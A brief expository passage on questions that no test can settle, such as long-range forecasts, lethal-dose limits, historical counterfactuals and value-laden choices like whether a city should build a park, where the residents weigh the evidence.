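### Questions that no test can settle

For some questions, the test comes too late or would be unethical. A forecast of a country's population in 2060 can be checked in 2060, but a government planning schools now can't wait that long. Researchers can't expose people to a suspected poison to find out how much is fatal. They have to rely on animal studies, accidental poisonings and known chemistry, and interpreting this evidence requires judgement.

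Other questions have no decisive test. Nobody can rerun 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo to see whether a world war would still have started. If the only copy of a letter burned, an AI reconstruction may be plausible, but nobody can compare it with the original. If an AI recommends that a city build a park instead of a car park, a survey can measure what residents prefer and a traffic model can estimate the delays, but it is up to the residents to decide how much weight each deserves.
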